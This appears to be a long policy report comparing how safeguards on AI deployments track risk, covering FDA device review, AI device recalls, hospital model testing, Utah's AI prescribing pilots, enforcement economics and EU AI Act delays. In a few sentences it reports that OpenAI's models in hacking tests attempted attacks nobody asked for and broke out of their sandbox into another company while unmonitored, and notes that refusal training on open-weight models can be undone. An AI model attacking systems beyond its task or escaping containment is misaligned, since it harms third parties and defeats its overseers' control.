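For decades, medicine has used stronger safeguards where the danger is greater, and researchers can see far more of the results than they can in the military. US regulators require more evidence for a pacemaker than for a bandage. Utah now lets an AI system prescribe acne creams, under supervision that loosens as evidence grows. But regulators never review much of the software hospitals use, so its safety depends on what each hospital can afford to test.

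### Device classes and the evidence they require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and it sorts devices into three classes by risk. Software can also be a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease.

| Class | Example | Usual route to market | Evidence the maker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Elastic bandage | Most need no review before sale | None in advance, though general rules on manufacturing and labelling apply |
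| II, moderate risk | Software that flags possible strokes on scans | 510(k) clearance | "Substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market |
| II, moderate risk, with no earlier device to compare | The first software of its kind | De Novo | Independent evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| III, high risk | Pacemaker | Premarket approval | Scientific proof of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

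Riskier classes of device therefore require more evidence. But the classes do little to distinguish AI tools from one another, because nearly all AI devices have gone through the 510(k) process. A tool that measures an organ and one that looks for bleeding in the brain may get the same kind of review, although a mistake by the second could be much more dangerous.

A 510(k) clearance doesn't normally require clinical data (Healthcare Brew, 2025). The FDA could clear a scan-reading tool after modest testing, a second tool because it is equivalent to the first, and a third because it is equivalent to the second, without anyone checking whether patients do better with any of them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence spread through such chains. Comparing new products this way is quick and makes sense for a slightly better thermometer,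 but it makes less sense for AI because two programs with the same purpose can fail on different patients.

### Software outside FDA review

Some hospital software isn't legally a medical device. A 2016 law exempts administrative tools, such as those for billing and scheduling. It also exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.

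In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on this kind of decision support. In its 2022 guidance, the agency had expected exempt software to offer a clinician several options. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA's exemption for software that advises doctors depends on the kind of data the software uses and whether a clinician can check its reasoning, not on how much harm a mistake would do. Software that recommends a blood thinner from a patient's written records could be exempt, while software that measures something harmless on a scan could need clearance. The agency couldn't review every program that offers advice, and doctors have always consulted textbooks and colleagues without its permission. But a busy doctor may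 accept a single plausible answer more readily than a list that forces a choice.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are one way to check whether the FDA's review catches faulty devices. In a recall, a company removes a device from use or corrects it, sometimes with a software update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked the FDA's recall records as of November 2024 for 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

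About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Some devices had several recalls, and only 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and the rest included physical hazards and software that was slow or stopped working.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their data, as for devices with it, after allowing for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from other companies. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

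### Whether missing tests cause recalls

Missing validation could plausibly cause recalls, because a clinical test might have revealed many of the diagnostic errors before the device went on sale. Companies that skip validation may also rush other work. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press listed companies to launch products faster. Another possible explanation is that listed companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

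A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for doubt. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it examined.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share recalled | Modelled chance of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
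| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

The last column gives the estimated chance for a typical device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems. In the raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. Once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics, the difference shrank to about a third of its original size. Even that is uncertain, because the estimate for devices with missing information ranges from a recall rate 16% lower than that of devices with a study to one 3.5 times as high.

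Recalls depended more on hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can break in ways that have nothing to do with its AI. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high.

But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after a device went on sale. If a company skips testing and then recalls the device because users report errors, those reports are part of how the missing test led to the recall, so adjusting for them hides some of the effect of skipping the test.

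Missing validation is probably both a cause of recalls and a sign of company habits that lead to them. The FDA could use a missing study to decide which devices to watch most closely, whatever the reason for the link, much as OSHA could use predicted injuries to choose which workplaces to inspect. The reason matters more for a rule requiring every company to do a study, which would prevent recalls only to the extent that testing finds faults. Comparing tested and untested devices from the same company would help show how much of the link is causal, because it would hold the company's habits constant.

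*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, but details of the study design for only four of those 13. Lee and colleagues recommend prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the test and cost more than tests on old records. Yet among the recalled devices in their own sample, those with prospective trials averaged about as many recalls (2.0 each) as those tested only on old records (1.9).

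Neither study shows whether riskier AI devices have weaker safeguards. The closest comparison is of recall rates. Companies had recalled 4.1% of the devices that must go to the FDA itself instead of an outside reviewer, a group that includes the high-risk ones, and 5.5% of the others. After adjustment, recalls were more common in the first group, but the margin of error included no difference.

### Which hospitals test their models

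An AI model that worked in its maker's tests can still do badly in a particular hospital. For example, a model trained mostly on middle-aged patients in a city may misjudge elderly patients in a farming county. A hospital can check for this by running the model on its own records and comparing the predictions with what happened to the patients. Researchers call this local evaluation.

Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2025, used a 2023 survey that 2,425 US hospitals answered. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them locally for accuracy and only 44% for bias, such as working less well for one ethnic group than another.

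Hospitals mostly used the models to predict how inpatients' health would change (92%), to identify high-risk outpatients (79%) and to help with scheduling (51%), according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Some of the models predict which patients will fall or get a serious infection, according to Tradeoffs, a health policy news organisation.

Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* quotes Nong's concern that hospitals with less money buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. If so, testing is weakest where a poor fit is most likely. Buying a model may not itself be the reason for less testing, since a hospital that can build a model also has analysts who can test one.

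The federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most said they evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after installation, but fewer did so for most or all of their models. A hospital could count as testing whether it tests one of its ten models or nine, so the share of hospitals that test is a poor measure of the share of models tested.

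Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy well, a problem that money alone won't solve. Suppose a hospital has 40 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a year, and its model catches 32 of them. The measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be from about 68% to 92%. If five of the 40 patients belong to a minority group, the hospital can learn almost nothing about whether the model works as well for them. A large hospital with 1,000 cases could measure both the overall rate and the rate for that group. Small hospitals could pool their records, or the vendor could test its model at a sample of them, which would also spread the cost.

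### Tools and hospitals

Riskier tools could get stronger safeguards even if hospitals with greater needs get weaker ones. In the invented example below, a rich hospital and a poor one use the same two tools. Both tools are riskier at the poor hospital because they fit its patients less well. Risk is measured per 10,000 patients.

| Deployment | Inherent risk | Coverage | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
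| Scheduling tool, rich hospital | 10 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Scheduling tool, poor hospital | 15 | 0.1 | 13.5 |
| Sepsis model, rich hospital | 100 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Sepsis model, poor hospital | 200 | 0.4 | 120 |

Each hospital protects patients better from the more dangerous tool, but each tool has less coverage at the hospital where that tool is riskier. If all four deployments were pooled, the weighted gap (0.45) would be smaller than the plain gap (0.50). Safeguards would therefore seem stronger where risk is higher, even though four-fifths of the remaining harm would come from the poor hospital's sepsis model.

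There is fairly good evidence that hospitals where AI is riskier have weaker safeguards, at least for testing, a pattern that resembles the inverse care law. But ASTP found that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were slower to adopt predictive AI, so some of the hospitals least able to test a model don't have one. A small hospital also has fewer patients, so its total risk may be lower than a big hospital's even if each of its patients is in more danger.

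It is much less clear how safeguards differ between tools. The University of Minnesota describes checks for bias in billing and scheduling tools as inconsistent, and ASTP found that these were the fastest-growing uses. Hospitals may be testing clinical models first, which would be sensible, but the published testing rates are by hospital and can't be used to compare a sepsis model with a scheduling tool. Veterans Affairs hospitals have to publish a list of their AI tools and the safeguards on each, but most hospitals don't. One more survey question, on which models a hospital had tested in the past year, would fill much of this gap.

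Scheduling tools can also cause harm. If a tool double-books patients who are predicted to miss their appointments, and poorer patients miss more appointments, the poorer patients who do turn up will wait longer.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has tried to link oversight to evidence within a single deployment. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a particular AI product. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit.

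In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The AI can choose only from a short list of approved treatments that go on the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. These limits reduce inherent risk before anyone reviews a prescription, since the wrong acne cream will rarely do lasting damage.

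Supervision then loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews only a sample.

Accounts of how physicians review prescriptions in Utah's AI pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians working independently, then reviews at least weekly, then a sample of 10% each month. The company also says a physician reviews every case that involves a side effect or a referral.

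Nolla says that to move to the next stage it needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't start before late December 2026. Nolla has to start with the strictest checks and can relax them only after meeting these requirements, whereas OpenAI added monitoring to its tests after they had gone wrong.

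Utah also seems to require more checks for riskier drugs. An earlier pilot lets Doctronic renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A third company, Legion, may renew psychiatric drugs but not antipsychotics or controlled substances, and its AI must refer a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, the Utah Department of Commerce says. Renewals may be safer in one respect because a doctor made the original decision to prescribe. Still, a mistake with a heart drug can kill, which is consistent with the larger number of reviews.

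Some doctors think Utah is moving too fast. When a letter urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot at once, it replied in April 2026 that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". He argues that AI prescribing should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though he doesn't necessarily oppose it.

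Nolla answers that many patients now wait a long time for a dermatologist or go without. That is fair, and for some patients the right comparison is no treatment. It is also a reason to measure whether the pilot reaches those patients or only people who would have seen a doctor anyway.

### What the reviews can miss

A pass mark of 95% is not very demanding for Nolla, which says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. It is also hard to tell from 100 patients whether the AI meets that mark. If physicians agreed with it only 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100.

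Small numbers are a bigger problem for rare harms. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so the pilot could pass this test without providing much evidence about how often they occur. The same test would be far too weak for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

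Once sampling starts, rare mistakes are easy to miss. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain the same dangerous error. A 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every case with a side effect helps only if patients connect the side effect to the cream and report it. The company could do better by sampling more heavily where the AI was unsure or the patient was unusual, while still checking some cases at random for problems nobody expected.

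Reviewing a larger sample wouldn't catch some mistakes. The reviews described so far cover prescriptions and referrals, so if the AI wrongly sends a patient away with a skincare plan and no prescription, a physician might never review the case. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also accept it as reasonable, even if they would have chosen differently on their own. The physician also works from the same photographs and answers as the AI, so if a patient leaves out a medicine they take, both will miss it.

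The reviewers are also not fully independent. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. In Gujarat, auditors gave much more accurate readings once the plants they checked no longer chose and paid them. Doctors may be harder to influence because they could lose their licences, but the company still has a strong interest in that 95% figure.

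The state has kept some protections. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes, and the state says the agreement isn't an endorsement. But Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. The app seems unlikely to qualify for the exemption for decision support, because it analyses images and, after the first stage, prescribes without a clinician's approval.

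The agreement also allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with state-vetted outside auditors. Utah could have those auditors choose treatments for a random set of patients, including some who got no prescription, without seeing what the AI chose. It could repeat this whenever Nolla changes the model, since 500 good results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

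## What the cases share and why mismatches arise

Safeguards rise with risk in some of the eight areas and fall in others. In several, nobody has measured both well enough to tell.

| Case | Measure of risk | Measure of safeguards | Direction of the gradient | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | Reported injuries | Planned inspections | Positive but uneven | Strong for recorded injuries, weak for slow or hidden harms |
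| Pollution | Independent samples and satellite readings | Inspections and air monitors | Positive for inspections in Gujarat, negative for American monitoring days | Strong |
| US federal agencies | High-impact label | Safeguards that agencies report | Unknown | Weak, because agencies don't report safeguards for other uses |
| Commercial agents | Autonomy | Published safety information | Mixed | Fair for disclosure, weak for protection |
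| Models inside AI companies | Chance of an attack nobody asked for | Monitoring and other protections | Negative for OpenAI's hacking tests before July 2026, positive in its later rules | Fair, but from one company |
| Hosted and open-weight models | Ability to help attackers | Resistance to misuse | Roughly flat in 2025, positive for the strongest hosted models in 2026 | Good for single models, weak for total risk |
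| Military uses | Type of use | Reviews, tests and human approval | Unknown | Weak, because of secrecy |
| Medicine | Device class, and how well a model suits a hospital's patients | Required evidence and local testing | Positive across device classes, negative across hospitals | Fairly good for hospitals, weak for comparing AI tools |

The three clearest cases of safeguards being weaker where risk was higher are narrow, and a single explanation is unlikely to fit them all. Polluters and cities adapted to a public monitoring schedule, OpenAI misjudged which work was dangerous, and some hospitals lacked the money and staff to test their models.

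### Why firms obey weak regulators

Economists usually start by comparing what it costs a firm to obey a rule with the penalty it expects for breaking it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a firm, the expected penalty is roughly

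*expected fine = chance of detection × fine*

New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for breaking its hiring law. If the city detected 6% of violations, the expected fine would be at most $90 a day, and an employer whose audit cost more than that would save money by skipping it. The city could raise the expected fine by catching more employers or fining them more. Becker thought the best level of enforcement leaves some offences unpunished, because police and courts are expensive.

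On this account, firms should break rules freely when inspections are rare and fines are small. But the economist Harrington claimed in 1988 that American firms obeyed pollution rules much of the time, although the EPA seldom inspected them and usually responded to a violation with only a letter ordering them to comply. This became known as the "Harrington paradox" (Nyborg and Telle, 2003, *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*).

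Harrington's explanation was that regulators group firms by their records. Firms in the good group get few inspections and small fines. If inspectors catch one breaking the rules, it moves to the bad group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are larger. It can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this model on 114 students acting as firms.

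| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine, in experimental dollars | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |

In one version, complying cost 200 a round. That was more than the expected fine in either group, so a firm that looked only at the current round would never comply. But a firm in the bad group that passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the good group, and each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, so later fines mattered too. A firm starting in the bad group could expect to lose about 877 in total if it complied there and cheated in the good group, compared with 1,500 if it never complied. When the chance of returning was only 10%, complying no longer saved money.

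The students complied 11% of the time in the good group and 63% of the time in the bad group, while the model predicts 0% and 100%. They responded in the direction Harrington expected, but less sharply. Cason and Gangadharan also cite research on American pulp and paper mills, where regulators inspected a firm more often for three to six months after catching it in a violation.

In Harrington's model, an outsider trying to measure a risk gradient would find that inspectors went least often to the firms that were breaking the rules. With the numbers above, firms would spend about 69% of their time in the good group, where they would break the rules and face a 20% chance of inspection, and 31% in the bad group, where they would obey the rules and face a 50% chance. Yet spreading the same number of inspections evenly would be worse. Every firm would face a 29% chance of inspection, and even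 with a fine of 300 for everyone, the expected fine would be only about 88, so no firm would comply.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that this result may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them, which is probably the usual situation with AI. Many AI deployments are also too new to have a record that the regulator could use to group them.

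A regulator must also be able to carry out its threats. Nyborg and Telle imagine 1,000 firms that would each have to pay $20,000 to comply, and a regulator that can impose $2 in fines for every dollar it spends on prosecution. With $1 million to spend, the regulator can fine every violator more than $20,000 only if fewer than 100 firms break the rules. If 500 do, the fine falls to $4,000 each, and the remaining firms have a reason to break the rules too. Federal agencies may have been in a similar position in April 2026, because the White House can force one agency to switch off a tool more easily than it can force ten that missed the same deadline.

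### Cost, influence and money

Safeguards may be weakest where speed and capability are worth the most. If riskier deployments cost more to protect but the maximum fine is the same for everyone, the owners of the riskiest deployments save the most by ignoring a rule that requires safeguards. A company would then probably drop safeguards from its most valuable work first and restore them when they become cheaper.

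The White House's complaint that bureaucracy had slowed military AI fits this account, as does the large amount of computing power that OpenAI's monitoring uses. But before July 2026 OpenAI monitored many of its advanced training runs, which were probably worth more to it than the hacking tests it left unmonitored. Anthropic also gave up sales when it withheld its strongest hacking model from the public. Regulators can have the opposite effect too. In a model by Garvie and Keeler, firms with higher clean-up costs usually receive more of a regulator's resources and face higher penalties.

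Another possibility is that powerful users win exemptions. If so, exemptions should depend more on who owns a system than on how dangerous it is. The EU's military exemption fits this well, because it covers an army's software for ordering spare parts as well as its software for choosing targets. It contributes to a pattern of weaker legal safeguards for riskier uses only because armies have unusually dangerous uses for AI. Influence isn't the only reason for the exemption, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

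Political influence explains less about American civilian agencies. Veterans Affairs, a very large department, reported on every required safeguard, and Homeland Security labelled its law enforcement tools high-impact more often than its other tools. The evidence for influence would be stronger if, among equally dangerous uses, those with politically stronger owners were released from safeguard requirements more often.

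A lack of money could produce a mismatch without anyone seeking an exemption. If the people most at risk depend on organisations that can't afford testing, we would expect richer organisations to test more and free or shared testing to close much of the gap. Richer hospitals do test more. But lack of money explains less about companies that develop AI than about organisations that buy it, since OpenAI could afford monitors and publicly traded firms made most of the recalled AI medical devices.

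### Thresholds and relabelling

When duties begin at a fixed threshold, owners have a reason to stay just below it. French labour law provides some of the best evidence. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a committee on health, safety and working conditions, appoint a union representative if its workers want one, and report its employment contracts to the government every month.

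In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used tax records to count French firms by size. The number of manufacturing firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees, a drop not seen in the United States. About 12% of French firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. The researchers estimated that the extra duties that begin at 50 employees cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

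The drop was less clear in a second set of records based on individual workers. The difference could be due to measurement error, or some firms may have changed how many employees they reported without changing how many they had.

A French firm that really stops at 49 employees is at least smaller than it would have been, but an agency that relabels an AI tool escapes the duties without changing the tool. If thresholds cause relabelling, cases should cluster just outside any threshold that owners know in advance and can influence. Federal agencies used the "principal basis" test to exempt 110 uses from presumed high-impact categories, and most of the New York employers that answered researchers' questions said the hiring law didn't cover them. By contrast, OSHA set its cutoffs only after employers had reported their workplace injuries, and researchers found no cluster below them.

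Owners can also make violations harder to find. Heyes (1994) pointed out that an inspector's chance of detecting pollution depends partly on the technology a firm uses, so more frequent inspections can push firms towards technology that is harder to inspect. Similarly, an employer might choose a chatbot whose influence on each decision is unclear over a simple scoring tool that auditors can test.

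Relabelling would leave the riskiest deployments with the weakest safeguards only if owners relabelled their most dangerous tools more often than their borderline ones. It is easier to argue that a document search tool isn't high-impact than that a cancer diagnosis tool isn't. If owners relabel mostly borderline tools, coverage will be lowest just below the threshold and higher well above it. Published risk scores for every exempted tool would show whether owners are relabelling mostly borderline tools or more dangerous ones.

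### Complaints, publicity and new capabilities

Oversight may go to the harms people notice. If so, slow or invisible harms would get less attention than sudden ones of equal severity, and safeguards would improve after a scandal mainly where it happened. Workplace inspections fit the first prediction, since injury records capture a crushed hand much better than a cancer that appears 20 years later. Complaints about hiring tools in New York were rare partly because applicants don't know which tools employers use.

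OSHA's planned inspections and the FDA's device classes, though, gave more attention to reported or expected danger and did not rely on complaints. Even an overseer who follows the news will often look in the right place if the harms reported there are usually the worst ones.

Safeguards may also lag behind new capabilities because nobody yet knows how a new model will fail. If so, coverage should be lowest when a deployment is new and rise as its owner learns how it fails. The riskiest deployments would then have the weakest safeguards only if they were also the newest. OpenAI's repeated additions to its monitoring fit this explanation best. Utah's prescribing pilots, which began with the strictest checks, show that the lag isn't inevitable.

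### The EU's postponed duties

The parts of the EU AI Act start on different dates, so the Act can be used to test whether the strictest duties arrive last. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law dated 8 July 2026, changed several of those dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
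| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's bans on uses in its highest risk tier came first, but among the uses it permits, the strictest duties arrive last. For 16 months, a shop must tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, while an employer's CV-screening tool doesn't have to meet any of the Act's high-risk requirements. During that period, the Act's own requirements are weaker for the riskier use, but actual protection may not be, because laws on data protection and product safety still apply.

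Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Lawmakers concluded that starting on time would raise the cost of compliance too much. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The European Commission, which proposed the delay in 2025, also warned that the lack of standards could slow innovation.

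These reasons fit the lag explanation. A ban doesn't need a standard for doing the banned thing safely, and a notice to chatbot users is simple to write. Rules for a dangerous use that remains legal are harder to write, because companies need to know how much accuracy, testing and human oversight is enough. The new bans took effect about four months after the amending law was published, which suggests lawmakers can also act quickly when a harm is widely known. Lawmakers described the spread of "nudification" apps as creating an urgent need for a ban.

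Industry influence may also have contributed to the delay, and the official reasons can't rule that out. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates. A later decision could help to separate industry influence from slow preparation. If Parliament and the Council postpone the duties again in 2027 even though the standards are ready, slow preparation won't explain the new delay.

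Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay postponed this problem without fixing it. If she is right, starting the duties on time would have added paperwork but little safety.

The delay could have lasting effects. If a provider lawfully sells at least one copy of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The delay will let more systems qualify for this exemption. Providers may also hesitate to make a safety improvement if it counts as a significant change.

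The same law could make relabelling somewhat easier. AI built into a product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". Lawmakers clarified that software meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function, and the provider decides what the software is meant for. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever its stated purpose. Providers that decide a listed use isn't high-risk will have less to enter in the EU's public database, although they must still document their reasons and show them to authorities on request.

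### Cases known because they went wrong

Dangerous deployments with weak safeguards may seem common only because their failures attract attention. Suppose there are 100 dangerous deployments and 900 fairly harmless ones, and strong safeguards protect 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the others. Suppose also that journalists report a failure only if somebody is seriously hurt, which happens only at five of the ten dangerous deployments with weak safeguards. Every reported case would then involve a dangerous deployment with weak safeguards, even though dangerous deployments are generally much better protected than the others.

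Much of the evidence about internal models and military AI could reflect which cases get reported. OpenAI published details of its missing monitors because its models had broken into another company, and Maven drew scrutiny after a strike on a school. Other companies and armies may have had strong safeguards that prevented similar failures, and those successes wouldn't have made the news.

Attention to failures doesn't explain the hospital evidence, since researchers surveyed thousands of hospitals without choosing those where a model had failed. Government testers also found weak safeguards on leading open-weight models that they had picked for their capabilities. Attention to failures can even hide a pattern of weaker safeguards on riskier work, because a company that barely monitors its most dangerous work may have no known failures to disclose.

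A random sample that included deployments with no known incidents would show whether riskier deployments really have weaker safeguards or only appear to because of how people learned about the cases. The pattern is real only if the riskier deployments in the sample have lower safeguard coverage.

### Safeguards that researchers didn't count

A deployment can lack the safeguards on a researcher's checklist but have others that work just as well. The Harrington paradox partly illustrates this. Pollution violations seem to have been far less common than the number of inspections and fines would suggest. As Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note, some researchers explain the extra compliance by social norms and company cultures that encourage obeying the rules, neither of which appears in a regulator's records.

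AI deployments have similar substitutes for standard safeguards, such as Anthropic's vetting of the partners who use its strongest hacking model and the Pentagon's own tests of Claude. A small software company may publish nothing about safety because its agent can reach only one harmless database. Dangerous deployments could have more of these substitutes than safe ones, since their owners have more to lose. Counting only standard safeguards would then make protection seem to weaken as risk rises, even if it stays level or gets stronger.

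Substitutes can also fail, as the sandbox around OpenAI's hacking tests did. An owner's statement that other safeguards exist is therefore weak evidence.

Testers could check whether riskier deployments have weaker safeguards by planting the same number of errors in copies of risky and harmless deployments and measuring the share that all the safeguards together stop. Suppose the risky deployments had half as many listed safeguards but stopped 95% of the errors, compared with 80% in the harmless ones. Other protections would then be making up for the missing safeguards. If the risky deployments stopped only 50%, their safeguards would be weaker overall.

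### Safeguards placed where they prevent the most harm

Even if riskier deployments do get weaker safeguards, that may not be a mistake. Becker argued for reducing total harm at a reasonable cost, which isn't the same as giving the worst offenders the most attention. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that regulators trying to reduce violations should direct extra enforcement at the facilities most likely to respond. Those may not be the most frequent violators, some of which may break the rules often because complying is unusually expensive for them.

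Open-weight models are a plausible AI example, because users can undo much of their refusal training. A dollar spent on monitoring a hosted model might prevent more harm than a dollar spent on that training, even if the open-weight model carried more total risk. The riskier model would then have less coverage, but moving money from monitoring to its refusal training would increase harm overall.

Regulators may also tolerate violations in some settings in return for better compliance in others. Heyes and Rickman (1999) model this in *Regulatory dealing* as an alternative to Harrington's explanation. Suppose a company has two plants, and the regulator overlooks a minor leak at one because the company has agreed to fix a serious leak at the other. A researcher who visited only the first plant would see neglect. Studying all of an owner's sites together would show whether tolerating violations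 at some had improved compliance at others.

Some of the cases are evidence against this more favourable view, because extra effort at the riskier end would probably have prevented a lot of harm. OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where it could expect the most, and OpenAI could have greatly reduced its models' attempted attacks with protections it already used in ChatGPT.

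Whether a company puts too little effort into safeguarding its risky deployments depends on how much harm an additional safeguard would prevent there compared with elsewhere. To measure this, the company could add the same amount of human review to a random half of its risky deployments and a random half of its safer ones, then compare the fall in serious errors per hour of review. If an hour of review prevented more harm at the risky deployments, they had been getting too little of the company's effort, but if it prevented less, their lower coverage would be a sensible use of a limited budget.
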